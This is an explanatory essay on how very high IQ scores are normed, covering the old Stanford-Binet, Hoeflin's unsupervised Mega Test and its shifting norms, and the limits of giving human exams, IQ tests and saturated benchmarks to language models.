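Demographers usually estimate that a little over 100 billion people have ever lived. A score of 200 would therefore have occurred about once or twice in history, and a score of 210 probably never. No study could check how rare such scores are. A score of 210 means only that a child's result is seven and a third standard deviations above the mean on a curve extended beyond the data.

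The gifted sample gives some reason to doubt the bell curve at lower scores too. One of the 108 children scored 180 on Verbal Comprehension, a level that only about two American children should reach if the curve is right. The sample also included scores of 26, which should be just as rare, on the Similarities, Matrix Reasoning and Digit Span subtests. NAGC's psychologists were looking for exceptional children, but they are unlikely to have found so many of the few such children in the country, so these scores are probably much more common than the curve implies.

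Some specialists think there are more highly gifted people than the bell curve predicts. Warne, Godwin and Smith (2013), in *Are There More Gifted People Than Would Be Expected*, call this the "overabundance hypothesis". It could be true of ratio IQs, as the excess of children above 180 in Terman's search suggests. It makes less sense for deviation IQs, which are supposed to show rank. If one child in 100,000 scores 180 on a deviation IQ test with a standard deviation of 15, those children's scores should instead be about 164.

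### Keeping the old Stanford-Binet

Some psychologists distrusted the newer tests and kept using Form L-M, the third edition of the Stanford-Binet. It came out in 1960 and got new norms in 1972. Like Terman's original scale, it grouped tasks by age, ending with a level called Superior Adult III. The next edition, published in 1986, no longer grouped tasks this way.

In 1992, Silverman and Kearney argued in *Don't Throw Away the Old Binet* that no other test could measure extraordinarily gifted children. They admitted that the old Binet was sexist, morbid and hard to administer, that its norms were twenty years old, and that it described a world in which men earned $20 a week. But they had worked with more than 200 children who scored above 160 on it, some of whom had been in unsuitable classes until they took it.

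They blamed the way publishers build tests. Elizabeth Hagen, one of the developers of the 1986 edition, had told Silverman about some nonverbal items that only children in gifted classes could solve. Hagen left them out because they were useful for too few people. According to Silverman and Kearney, the publisher at first planned to stop that edition's scores at 148, and Robert Thorndike, another developer, was very reluctant to extrapolate beyond that score. In *Lost*, Silverman complains that other tests also have too few difficult items and no norms beyond the third or fourth standard deviation.

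Silverman and Kearney recommended giving a newer test first, then Form L-M to any child who scored 17 or more on at least three subtests. Gilman and Revel, in *Current Use of the Stanford Binet, Form L-M*, compare this approach to the talent searches and report that Julian Stanley considered Form L-M the original above-level test. They also quote a December 1997 letter in which the publisher, Riverside, called the form's continued use for gifted children "reasonable and sound" until a new edition was ready.

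Children often scored far higher on Stanford-Binet Form L-M than on newer tests. Seven children in Maine scored between 139 and 155 on newer tests and between 169 and 194 on Form L-M. Silverman and Kearney describe another child who scored 137 on a Wechsler test and at least 229 on Form L-M a year later. That child was nine and missed only two items, so Form L-M also had too few hard questions to measure the child's full ability.

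Old norms may explain part of the differences. Average performance on IQ tests rose over the twentieth century (the Flynn effect), so old norms inflate scores. Gilman and Revel use the common estimate of a third of a point per year, which gives eight or nine points by the late 1990s for norms from 1972. By 2026 the figure would be 18 points if the rise had continued at the same rate. Gilman and Revel doubt that the effect applies fully to gifted children, and attribute the rest of the difference to Form L-M's higher ceiling.

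Ruf (2003), in *Use of the SB5 in the Assessment of High Abilities*, a bulletin from Riverside, gives a better explanation for most of it. Form L-M's scores are ratio IQs with a small adjustment:

revised IQ = (ratio IQ − average ratio IQ at that age) × K + 100

K is a number close to 1 that makes the spread of scores similar across ages. It does not turn the score into a rank, so very high scores remain more common than on a modern test. Ruf therefore credits Form L-M with a high range of available scores but not necessarily a high ceiling. A profoundly gifted child could run out of hard tasks before the age of ten.

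One of Ruf's cases shows how much a deviation IQ and a ratio IQ can differ. Joseph, aged five and a half, took the fifth edition of the Stanford-Binet (SB5) and performed like an average child of 9 years and 2 months. His deviation IQ was 145. Dividing that higher age by his actual age and multiplying by 100 gives a ratio IQ of 167 from the same answers. A psychologist who saw 145 on one report and 167 on another might easily think that the second test had measured ability the first had missed.

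Units explain only part of the difference between Form L-M and SB5 scores. Ruf lists 19 gifted people who took both tests. They averaged 154 on Form L-M and 128 on the SB5, and the two sets of scores correlated at only about 0.48. One person scored 142 on the SB5 and 138 on Form L-M, while another scored 126 and 181. If the tests differed only in their units, they would have ranked these people in roughly the same order. The narrow range of ability weakens the correlation, and some of them may have taken the tests years apart. But the tests also measure different things. About 60% of Form L-M's items test knowledge and reasoning, and a child could reach its top level with one or two great strengths. The SB5 gives equal weight to five abilities, including working memory.

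### The Stanford-Binet's extended IQ

Riverside designed the Stanford-Binet Fifth Edition (SB5), published in 2003, partly to replace Form L-M for gifted children. Roid's *SB5 Interpretive Manual* (2003) introduced an Extended IQ scale that goes up to 225. On a bell curve, that score would occur about once in 25 quadrillion people. Ruf calls the scale experimental and warns psychologists not to expect many scores above 160.

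A few people in the norm group had scored above 200 on Form L-M, but none scored above 148 on the trial version of the SB5. Ruf takes this to mean that they were extremely able but not as rare as the old scores suggested, which fits what we know about ratio IQs. Alternatively, the SB5 may have been unable to measure their full ability. One of Ruf's cases, a seventeen-year-old called Tyler, had an IQ of 146 with the maximum score on six of the ten subtests. His lower scores on the other four kept his total down, and harder questions on the six might have raised it.

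Even specialists can miscalculate how rare very high scores are. Ruf writes that the bell curve predicts about 933 Americans with an IQ above 160. For a population of about 290 million, the correct number is roughly 9,200, about ten times as many, so a school district that relied on Ruf's figure would plan for too few of these children.

The newer SB5 did not satisfy everyone. In *Gifted and highly gifted students*, Minton and Pratt (2006) found that elementary pupils in gifted programmes scored significantly lower on it than on the third edition of the Wechsler scale. Riverside still let psychologists use Form L-M alongside the SB5. In a later handbook chapter, Silverman continued to recommend ratio IQs and supplementary tests for finding exceptionally gifted children.

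### Choosing a score for a child

Psychologists who seek scores above a test's usual ceiling are usually trying to get a child better schooling. Gilman and Revel compare two children who both score 145 on a Wechsler test. If one also scores 145 on Form L-M, a school for gifted children or some honours classes might be enough. If the other scores 195, they would consider moving the child several grades ahead. They also worry that doctors may mistake such a child's energy and intensity for an attention disorder.

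These practical observations come from people who have met many more exceptionally gifted children than most psychologists have, but who also had an interest in the result. Barbara Gilman and Linda Silverman both worked at the Gifted Development Center in Denver, which tests such children, and later helped write the WISC-V extended norms. The norms' lead author worked for Pearson, which sells the test.

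The choice of composite often matters more than the choice of norms table. The gifted children in Pearson's sample averaged 140.7 in Verbal Comprehension but only 112.7 in Processing Speed. Full-scale IQ includes a speeded subtest, so a child who reasons very well but writes slowly may miss the cut-off for a programme. NAGC's *Use of the WISC-V for Gifted and Twice Exceptional Identification* sets out guidelines for such children, including those who are both gifted and disabled. According to the Gifted Development Center's *Important News for Gifted Children tested on the WISC-V*, schools following these guidelines should not require a full-scale IQ and can use one of several other composites instead.

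This is sensible for a child with an obvious weakness, but it makes errors near the top worse. The highest of fourteen composites will tend to be one on which the child was lucky. If it also combines only two subtests and is scored from an extended table, one or two lucky answers can add more than ten points. Child A's 180 in Verbal Comprehension is a good reason to offer harder reading and discussion, but not to tell the parents that only one other child in the country is as able.

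Knowing what a child can do may be more useful for decisions about schooling than knowing how rare that ability is. The SB5 measures this with "change-sensitive scores", which come from the Rasch model and put children of all ages on one scale, with the average ten-year-old at 500. Joseph scored 497. Albert, a boy of exactly the same age, had an IQ of 132 and a change-sensitive score of 490, the average for a child of 7 years and 8 months. A teacher can see from these scores that both boys need work well beyond first grade and that Joseph is about a year and a half further ahead.

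## Unsupervised tests for the one in a million

A psychologist can give a very bright child a test written for older people, but there is no older group whose tests would be harder for a very bright adult. Publishers had little reason to write harder questions for so few people, so from the late 1970s amateurs wrote tests of very hard puzzles and founded societies for the people who scored highest on them.

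Omni, a magazine of popular science and science fiction, made two of these tests famous. It published Kevin Langdon's adult intelligence test in 1979 and Ronald Hoeflin's Mega Test in April 1985. Hoeflin, a librarian who later earned a doctorate in philosophy, had founded the Mega Society in 1982 for people at the one-in-a-million level of intelligence. That level is an IQ of 176 on his scale, which has a standard deviation of 16.

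### Forty-eight puzzles and no time limit

*Do the Mega and Titan Tests Yield Accurate Results?* (Redvaldsen, 2020) describes the Mega Test, which has 24 verbal analogies, 12 spatial problems, 6 number series and 6 other numerical problems. People took it at home with no time limit, though Hoeflin suggested spending no more than a month on it. They could use reference books and a pocket calculator. Hoeflin wanted to reward reasoning over speed, and he had no way of gathering enough able people in a supervised room.

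The reference books made some of the analogies easy. In one, the reader has to find the word that goes with "day" as "nocturnal" goes with "night", which a thesaurus will supply. Other problems took real work, such as one in the Titan Test, Hoeflin's second test for Omni (1990). An ant sits at each corner of a solid and crawls along a randomly chosen edge, and the reader has to find the probability that no two ants meet. On a tetrahedron, the four ants can choose their edges in 81 ways, and they avoid each other only in the 6 where all four go round in one loop. On an icosahedron, there are about 244 million combinations.

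Redvaldsen counted 3,258 Omni readers who sent in answers to the Mega Test. They averaged 15 out of 48, with a standard deviation of 8.24. Only 21 got 40 or more right, and nobody got more than 45.

### How a raw score became an IQ

Hoeflin had no norm group. He asked volunteers to report their scores on earlier tests, and used these to convert Mega scores to IQs. The simplest conversion is a straight line:

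IQ = average earlier IQ + (spread of earlier IQs ÷ spread of Mega scores) × (Mega score − average Mega score)

Hoeflin used this for his first and third attempts. In a May 1987 report on the Mega Society's website, he called it an oversimplification. On the third attempt, he assigned a perfect score an IQ of 190, which only one person in a hundred million should reach.

Hoeflin's fourth attempt matched the distribution of Mega Test scores with those of five earlier tests, including the Wechsler scale for adults (WAIS), the Stanford-Binet and Langdon's test. He worked through each test in steps of a quarter of a standard deviation. On one of them, the California Test of Mental Maturity, nine volunteers had reported an IQ of 132 or less. Nine people in the same group had got 7 or fewer right on the Mega Test, so he matched 7 correct answers with an IQ of 132. For this IQ, the matching scores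 from the five tests ranged from 2 to 13 correct, and he used their average, 7.4.

Matching distributions does not require the nine people with the lowest IQs to be the nine with the lowest Mega scores. In Redvaldsen's published data on the California test, eight people reported IQs of 132 or less and eight got 7 or fewer right on the Mega Test, but only one person is in both groups. Four of those with the lowest IQs got 23 or 24 right. Matching distributions produces a neat conversion table even if the two tests are unrelated, so the table is not evidence that the Mega Test measures intelligence.

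Hoeflin published six normings by 1989. The table compares two of them with Redvaldsen's.

| Correct answers | Hoeflin, 1987 | Hoeflin, 1989 | Redvaldsen, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 133 | 133 | 127 |
| 24 | 150 | 150 | 143 |
| 36 | 164 | 164 | 154 |
| 43 | 172 | 177 | 165 |
| 44 | 174 | 180 | 167 |

On a bell curve, 43 correct answers would put someone at about one in 1.3 million by Hoeflin's 1989 figures and one in 41,000 by Redvaldsen's. Such differences mattered to people who wanted to join a society. One test-taker wrote to Hoeflin in 1987 that "the latest renorming seems to have increased my intelligence substantially". The test-taker also suggested modelling the chance of answering each question as a function of a single ability, which is the basic idea of item response theory. Redvaldsen recommended the same approach 33 years later.

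### Why the norms fail at the top

To set a norm at one in a million, Hoeflin needed volunteers with trustworthy scores at that level, but the standard tests did not go that high. Redvaldsen used 121 earlier scores from three standard tests, and only two were more than four standard deviations above average. One of those two people got 43 right on the Mega Test and the other got 15.

Hoeflin's graph was almost straight from 2 to 3.5 standard deviations above the mean and then dipped. He suspected that regression to the mean caused the dip, and advised using a line extended from the lower scores. At 4.5 standard deviations, most of the earlier tests no longer provided data, and he thought the result there might depend on Langdon's test. But like Hoeflin's test, that one was unsupervised, and Langdon had normed it from scores that volunteers reported.

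Hoeflin set the last part of the scale using the number of high scorers. About 9 volunteers had scored above the level he put at one in 300,000, so about 3 should be at the one-in-a-million level. This suggested a score of 45 for that level, and he adjusted the curve to fit.

Some of the earlier scores were also on the wrong scale. Many volunteers reported Stanford-Binet IQs higher than an adult could get, so Redvaldsen concluded that a large share dated from childhood and left them out. Hoeflin had used them, which made Mega scores look rarer than they are, because very high childhood scores were more common than the bell curve predicts.

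By the sixth norming, Hoeflin was relying on SAT scores, which he had thrown out in 1987 because converting them to the general population was too speculative. In *Excerpt from a Letter from Ron Hoeflin on Mega Test Renorming* (1998), he explains that he used 222 reported SAT scores to set the norms up to 39 correct answers and extrapolated above that. He was then considering moving the one-in-a-million level from 43 correct answers back to 46.

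Langdon was also sceptical. In an article on the Mega Society's site, he argued that careless mistakes and small flaws in the questions obscure real differences near the top. A year later he wrote for the Mega Society that fewer than fifteen people had come within a point of the one-in-a-million score on his test or Hoeflin's, and he proposed lowering the society's standard to one in 300,000.

The volunteers also chose themselves. Hoeflin's second norming had ranked the top scorers as if they were a random sample of very able people. He abandoned it because abler people are probably more likely to try such a test. Redvaldsen's norming has the same weakness. It puts the average reader at an IQ of 137 and spreads the 1,566 people at or above average along the bell curve. If Hoeflin was right about who volunteers, Redvaldsen's highest IQs are too low. Redvaldsen still concludes that the Mega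 Test reaches the one-in-a-million level, at 46, 47 or 48 correct, though no reader in the sample scored above 45. A population expected to include 1,566 people above 137 would number about 150,000, and would have only about a one in seven chance of including anyone at that level.

People's memory of their own scores is another source of error. An editor of the Mega Society's journal had met several people who claimed perfect SAT scores. Astral Codex Ten's *The Mystery Of Internet Survey IQs* gives better evidence. People in an online survey who reported an earlier IQ gave an average of 131, but averaged 114 when tested. The reported and tested scores correlated at 0.54, but the relation did not hold above about 140, the range that mattered most for the Mega Test's norms. The survey was not of Omni readers, who may have been more accurate, but nobody checked the scores they reported.

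Nobody could check who had done the work either, and a reader could ask a mathematician friend for help. Mensa, the largest high-IQ society, does not accept scores from unsupervised tests.

### The highest IQ in the Guinness book

From 1985 to 1989 the Guinness Book of World Records listed the American columnist Marilyn vos Savant under "Highest IQ". Guinness cited two tests whose IQs were not on the same scale.

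The record figure, 228, was a ratio IQ. Vos Savant says she took the 1937 Stanford-Binet in September 1956, just after turning ten, and reached a mental age of 22 years and 10 months, or 274 months. Dividing that by 120 months, the age of a ten-year-old, and multiplying by 100 gives 228. Like other very high ratio IQs, this number gives little indication of how rare her ability was.

The second figure came from the Mega Test, on which she got 46 right at her first attempt. Hoeflin placed this 5.4 standard deviations above the mean:

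100 + 5.4 × 16 = 186

About one person in 30 million would score that high on a bell curve, but fewer than 4,000 people had taken the test when Hoeflin made his 1989 norms. Langdon put the same 46 answers at about 176. Redvaldsen said only that they were worth more than 170. All three agree that the result was extraordinary for this test, but they differ over how far to extend a curve past the data.

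Guinness dropped the category in 1990 because it considered IQ tests too unreliable to identify a single record holder. Vos Savant herself thinks that intelligence has so many parts that attempts to measure it are useless.

### What the tests could measure

Psychologists have published very little about these tests. Roger Carlson wrote the main review, in the reference series *Test Critiques* (1991). He found Hoeflin's approach inventive but thought Hoeflin was "overinterpreting the weak data of a self-selected sample". He also thought a test taken at home with a library might measure resourcefulness as much as intelligence. Most of the other evidence comes from the test-makers' own reports.

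Redvaldsen calls the tests reliable because any marker would give the same score, but this shows only that the marking is consistent. Redvaldsen also prints the scores of 83 people who took both of Hoeflin's tests. The two sets of scores correlate at about 0.86, so the tests measure something fairly consistently. Some of this agreement may not reflect ability, since each person probably had the same patience, books and helpers both times.

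The Mega Test agreed much less well with other tests. Redvaldsen cites Carlson's correlations of 0.565 with the Army General Classification Test, 0.562 with the Cattell, 0.374 with the Stanford-Binet and only 0.137 with the WAIS. In *Reply to Rick Rosner on Comparative Statistics*, Langdon reports an overall correlation of 0.36 across 98 pairs of scores, though he found 0.61 with his own test in a different calculation.

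The volunteers' narrow range of ability would have weakened the correlations, so low figures do not prove that the Mega Test was bad. In *Reply to Grady Towers*, Langdon argues for correcting for this and arrives at 0.784 for one pair of tests. The usual formula gives that result for a correlation of 0.60 if the test-takers' IQs have a standard deviation of 9.5 instead of 16. The same correction raises 0.36 to about 0.54, but it raises the WAIS correlation of 0.137 only to a little over 0.2. Redvaldsen lists 25 people with WAIS scores, and in a group that small, 0.137 is compatible with a true value from about −0.27 to 0.50.

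A correlation of 0.36 greatly affects what a high score means. Suppose volunteers averaged 140 on an earlier test, with a standard deviation of 10. Someone two standard deviations above the group's average on the Mega Test gets a matched IQ of 160, but the best prediction of that person's score on the earlier test is only 147.

Hoeflin wrote questions that very able people found hard. Of the 25 volunteers with WAIS scores, 23 had IQs between 125 and 152, and their Mega scores ran from 5 to 33. A perfect score was four standard deviations above the average Omni reader's, which left plenty of room to measure high scorers. Professional test-makers have aimed for as much room. MITRE (2021), an American research organisation, describes reasoning tests whose maximum scores are at least four standard deviations above the average of a highly educated sample. The developers tried these tests on at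 least 2,000 people, in equal numbers from five levels of education between the later years of college and a doctorate. Hoeflin's sample was larger, but he had no control over who was in it.

Harder-looking questions did not guarantee a higher ceiling. Hoeflin designed the Titan Test to be harder than the Mega Test, but Redvaldsen finds that it reaches only the one-in-100,000 level. The 391 readers who tried it may have been a more select group, which would make high scores look less rare. Some questions were also variations on one theme, like the five about ants, so solving one helped a reader solve the others.

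### When the answers got out

Once someone posts the answer to a puzzle, a correct answer no longer shows that the test-taker can solve it. In late 1999 people discussed the Mega Test so openly in forums that Darryl Miyaguchi removed the test from his website, *Uncommonly Difficult IQ Tests*. The Mega Society now rejects Mega Test scores from after 1994, five years before this public leak. It switched to the Titan Test, but retired that in 2020 for the same reason.

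Replacing such a test takes a long time. Hoeflin picked the Titan Test's questions from six trial tests that volunteers attempted between 1985 and 1988. In 2004 some members of the Mega Society were in the early stages of developing an online test that would never repeat a question.

The society now accepts two of Hoeflin's later tests, including the Ultra Test, on which it requires a score of 70 out of 72. *Ultra Test Results* (Hoeflin, 1997) reports norms for that test based on 33 people, whose highest score was 68.

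## Human examinations given to language models

The Mega Test's norms were flawed, but they compared people with other people. AI companies also give human exams to language models, which are programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. When a model takes the SAT, the bar exam or an IQ test, it is taking a test designed for people.

The best-known results are in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI gave GPT-4 about thirty exams without training it specially for them. GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 in SAT mathematics and 169 out of 170 on the verbal part of the GRE, a graduate school admissions test. It scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated version of the bar exam, which American law graduates take to qualify as lawyers. OpenAI put this at about the 90th percentile, compared with about the 10th for the previous model, GPT-3.5.

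GPT-4's other results were uneven. In AP English Literature, a college-level exam for high school students, it scored between the 8th and 22nd percentiles. On the AMC 10, a mathematics contest for pupils up to tenth grade, it got 30 points out of 150, the average for random guessing. On the AMC 12, a harder contest for pupils up to twelfth grade, it got 60. With only 25 questions in each contest, the difference could be chance, but a teacher would be surprised to see a pupil do better on the harder one.

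### Ahead of 90% of whom?

GPT-4 scored 700 in SAT mathematics, higher than about 89% of ordinary SAT takers. In SMPY's searches, a score of 700 before age thirteen placed a child in the top 1 in 10,000 for their age, though the test has changed since. GPT-4 has no age group, so anyone who reports a percentile for it has to choose a comparison group.

Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, showed how much the choice of comparison group matters. The organisation that writes the bar exam publishes no percentiles, and OpenAI gave no source for the percentile it reported for GPT-4. That percentile matches a chart from the February 2019 exam in Illinois, which puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile. But most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July, so they are an unusually weak group. The table gives GPT-4's percentile in four groups.

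| Norm group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test-takers | 90 | 95 | 69 |
| July test-takers | 68 | 86 | 48 |
| First-time test-takers | 62 | 79 | 42 |
| People who passed | 45 | 69 | 15 |

For the last two rows, Martínez assumed that first-timers' scores follow a bell curve. Their average on the multiple-choice half is 143.8, which implies an average of 287.6 on the whole exam, and New York's pass rate implies a standard deviation of about 35. On this curve, 298 is ahead of 62% of first-timers. About 31% of them score below 270, the most common passing mark. Without those people, GPT-4 is ahead of 31 of the remaining 69, or 45%. (The paper's abstract gives 48%.)

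VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the researchers who ran the simulated exam rejected Martínez's conclusion. Still, a law firm comparing a model with its own lawyers would learn more from the last row than the first.

Martínez gave GPT-4 the multiple-choice half of the test again and got almost the same result, 75.6% correct against the original 75.7%. The score also depended on the prompt, ranging from 70.9% with a bare request to answer the question to 79.5% with detailed instructions and worked examples. The essay marks are less certain because the original graders did not follow the official procedure.

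### IQ tests with too little room

The website TrackingAI gives new models Mensa Norway's online *IQ Test*, which has 35 visual puzzles, a 25-minute time limit, and scores from 85 to 145. OpenAI's o3 led the ranking in June 2025 with 135, according to Voronoi's *Comparing the IQ of AI Models* (2025). Jaš (2025) analysed scores like these and found that models released in the previous year were often in the top tenth of the human distribution. Pulse's *The Smartest AI Models of 2026* (2026) reports that Grok-4.20 Expert Mode and GPT 5.4 Pro had tied at 145 by April 2026. Since the test stops at 145, the tie doesn't show that the two models are equally good.

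In 2025 the ten highest-ranked models were all text-only versions. A text-only model needs someone to describe the patterns in words, and that description may solve part of the problem. This mattered less by April 2026, since the version of GPT 5.4 Pro that reached 145 could process images.

Researchers have also given models the Wechsler scale for adults (WAIS-IV). *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI* (2024) left out the processing-speed subtests because there was no clear way to give them to a model and still use the human norms. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues, 2026) reports results for six models from 2024. Clinical psychologists scored these tests by the usual rules.

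| Model | Verbal comprehension | Working memory | Perceptual reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 136 | 150 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | 141 | 150 | 58 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 114 | 139 | 50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 141 | 145 | 50 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 138 | 150 | 52 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 145 | 145 | 81 |

These models were too strong for the working memory part of the test, where three of them scored the maximum of 150. They were too weak for the perceptual reasoning part, where three scored 50, lower than about 999 people in 1,000.

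GPT-4o's three scores average 116. A person with that average would probably be somewhat above average in all three areas, but GPT-4o was not close to 116 in any of them. A total score is useful for people because their abilities tend to be correlated. If working memory and perceptual reasoning correlate at 0.6 in people, the formula DeVoss used for Terman's children gives a standard deviation of about 13 points for the difference between the two scores. GPT-4o's difference of 92 points is almost seven times that, so probably no person has ever had such a profile. Replacing one visual subtest with a verbal one could also change GPT-4o's total by many points, but would change most people's totals very little.

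*Do great minds think alike?* (2024) uses item response theory to compare people and question-answering systems, and argues that a single scale of ability is too limiting to tell these test-takers apart.

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues then wrote a harder test of 428 questions and used an older model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, as the baseline instead of people. People taking the WAIS-IV have to remember at most nine digits, while the new test has sequences of up to 1,600. Gemini 3.0 Flash still answered every question in all four memory subtests correctly, and the researchers accept that the test will soon need replacing.

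They suggest that the models' visual weakness may come from their basic design, but their own newer results make this less convincing. On a set of algebra puzzles about balancing scales, Gemini 1.5 Flash got 46% right when the puzzles were in words and 31% when they were in pictures. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 97% right in both forms. At finding what is missing from a picture, it scored 80%, compared with 53% for the older model.

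### Are the same questions hard for both?

A more basic problem with the memory results is that the same subtest may measure memory in people and something closer to accurate copying in models. A person hears the examiner read the digits aloud once and has to remember them, whereas a language model still has them in its input when it answers.

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests. Comparing scores across two groups requires measurement invariance, which means that equally able test-takers have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. Their example of a test used outside its population is giving the SAT to young children. Talent searches have done something close to this with useful results, but the questions' order of difficulty was almost the same for both age groups, with a correlation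 of 0.95. The evidence for a similar match between humans and language models is much weaker.

*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares question difficulty for people and for 21 models on four exams. It treats the models as a class of students, uses the Rasch model to estimate how hard each question was for them, and correlates these estimates with the difficulty for real test-takers. The last two columns show the share of questions that about 90% of the models answered correctly.

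| Exam | Questions | Correlation of difficulties | Nearly all models correct, all questions | Nearly all models correct, hardest third for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 667 | 0.13 | 75.6% | 70.4% |
| Cambridge English reading | 793 | 0.31 | 35.6% | 22.1% |
| SAT reading and writing | 1,338 | 0.30 | 45.5% | 25.5% |
| SAT mathematics | 1,385 | 0.39 | 54.6% | 32.2% |

In medicine, the questions that people found hardest were barely harder for the models than the other questions. A question about a rare disease may be difficult for a student who has never seen a case, but a model may have read about the disease many times.

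These correlations probably exaggerate the difference. When nearly every model gets a question right, we can't tell how hard it is for models, so the ceiling hides any agreement between model and human difficulty. Also, only 21 models answered each question, and the human difficulties for the SAT had just three levels. Better data would raise the correlations, but it seems unlikely to bring them near 0.95.

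In other comparisons, the match between human and model difficulty varies with the kind of task. *RIDE* (2025) finds that competition mathematics problems people rate as harder also tend to be harder for models, with a correlation of about −0.52 between rated difficulty and model accuracy. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) finds weak positive correlations between human and model difficulty for grade-school science questions, but mostly none or negative ones for MMLU-Pro, a set of harder questions from many academic subjects.

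The closest agreement between models and people is in *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (2025), a study of sentences that first lead the reader to a wrong interpretation, such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods." The types of sentence that confused people also tended to confuse models, and larger models resembled people more closely. The agreement may be because the task is about language itself, which the models learned from human writing.

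Choosing rarer words is a familiar way to make a vocabulary test harder, but it can fail with language models. Terman could write harder questions for his gifted adults this way. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues did the same in their new test, but the models scored about as well on rare words as on common ones. Even the weakest model got 96% right.

### Same total, different mistakes

Psychologists test for differential item functioning to find which questions favor one group over another. A question favors a group if members of that group do better on it than people from the other group with the same score on the rest of the test. Comparing whole lists of difficulties does not identify these questions. In 2026, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues applied this method to people and chatbots in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*.

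Six chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic took two tests 20 times each. One was a 22-question chemistry test that 931 high school students had taken, and the other was the 40-question mathematics section of a university entrance exam, which over 4,800 people had taken. The stricter of two statistical methods flagged 10 of the 22 chemistry questions and 10 of the 40 mathematics questions.

In chemistry, the students and chatbots had similar average scores, 71% and 76%. But in the published results for the 22 questions, the correlation between the two groups' success rates was about −0.07. With so few questions, the true figure could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.4. On a question about whether mass changes during a reaction, 48% of the students and 98% of the chatbots' attempts were correct. On another, which required comparing the volumes of gases, the figures were 78% and 37%. Two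 chemistry experts concluded that the chatbots did well when a question called for applying a formal rule, and worse with diagrams, subtle wording and long calculations.

Zeinfeld and colleagues checked for false alarms by replacing the chatbots with randomly chosen students 50 times. The stricter method then flagged no mathematics questions and repeatedly flagged only a few chemistry questions. However, 120 attempts by six chatbots are not like 120 different students. A fairer check would use six students' answer sheets, each copied 20 times, because that group might also look unusual.

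Models also make different mistakes from people. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.315, across about 500 reading questions, between how often simulated test-takers chose each wrong answer and how often real people did. Strugatski and Alexandron (2025) proposed using such differences to catch students who cheat with AI on multiple-choice exams, in *Applying IRT to Distinguish Between Human and Generative AI Responses*.

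For the same reason, test-makers can't easily try out new questions on models instead of people. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) describes a case where the typical error in estimated difficulty was 1.90, on questions whose difficulties ranged from −2 to 2. If those difficulties were evenly spread, rating every question as average would have given an error of about 1.15. Asking a strong model to act like a weak student does not help much. When Li and colleagues tried this, accuracy usually changed by less than one percentage point.

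### Questions the model has already seen

The Mega Society stopped accepting scores from tests whose answers had leaked. A language model's training data may include any published test, along with the answers.

When o3 came out, it scored 136 on the Mensa Norway test but only 116 on a test that TrackingAI had kept offline, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI's o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*. The 20-point difference could mean that o3 had already seen the Mensa puzzles. The offline test could also have been harder or had stricter norms, which outsiders can't easily check because the test is unpublished.

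Memorised answers can raise a weak model's score far more than a strong one's. Suppose a model already knows the answers to 10 questions on the 40-item hard test from the first section. If its real ability is 3, its expected score rises from 20 to 25, and its estimated ability rises to about 3.5. If its real ability is 0, its expected score rises from 2 to 11, and its estimated ability rises to about 2.1. The apparent gap between two such models shrinks from 3 units to 1.4.

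OpenAI found that GPT-4 had seen a minority of the exam questions during training. The company scored each exam with and without those questions and reported the lower result. This method catches questions that appear word for word in the training data, but reworded versions are harder to find. A model may also have practised on thousands of similar puzzles without seeing the ones on the test. Such a model has learned something real, as a coached student has, but the test's norms come from people who mostly had no such practice.

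### What a human score can be used for

Human exams still have advantages over many tests written for AI. Specialists choose their content, and many people have tried the questions. More than 300 medical students answered each of the licensing questions that Li and colleagues used. Most readers also have some idea how hard it is to pass the bar exam, while few know what 60% on a new AI test means. Even Sühr and colleagues accept that comparing models with people on human tests can offer valuable insights.

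Some uses don't require measurement invariance. A teacher who wants to know whether pupils could cheat with a chatbot only needs its mark on that exam. Human exams can also show progress from one model to the next, provided that neither has seen the questions. In all three of the groups he preferred to the February one, Martínez put GPT-3.5 at or below the 2nd percentile and GPT-4 between the 45th and 68th. The improvement was large in every group, though its size varied.

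Conclusions about anything outside the exam are much harder to justify. An employer can assume that a law graduate who passes the bar exam has many other abilities that usually come with passing, such as noticing that a client has left something out, but a model's score doesn't justify that assumption. SMPY's findings about what early SAT scores predict don't carry over to models, which find different questions hard than people do. To learn what a model's bar exam score predicts, researchers would have to compare models' scores with how well they do actual legal work.

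A human-normed score also can't show how rare a model's ability is. About one person in 740 would reach an IQ of 145, but that frequency applies only to people. A model's score of 145 on the Mensa Norway test is the number of puzzles it solved, converted to an IQ with a table made for people.

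## Placing saturated AI benchmarks on one scale

Researchers mostly compare AI systems on benchmarks written for AI. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that these benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, whereas talent searches used the SAT for decades.

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 widely used text-based benchmarks and found that 29 were saturated by their measure, 14 very strongly.

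### When a benchmark counts as saturated

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are too close together to separate statistically and are also near the highest score the benchmark allows. If the scores are close together but well below the maximum, they call the benchmark stagnated. For example, a set of hard mathematics problems is stagnated if the best five models all score about 30%. Those scores can still rise, and a new way of training models may spread them out again.

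Their index compares the gap between the first and fifth models with the gap's standard error:

R = (first model's score − fifth model's score) / standard error of the gap

S = exp(−R²)

S is 1 when the first- and fifth-ranked models tie, and falls towards 0 as the gap between them grows. Akhtar and colleagues treat 0.7 or more as high saturation, which means a gap of less than about 0.6 standard errors.

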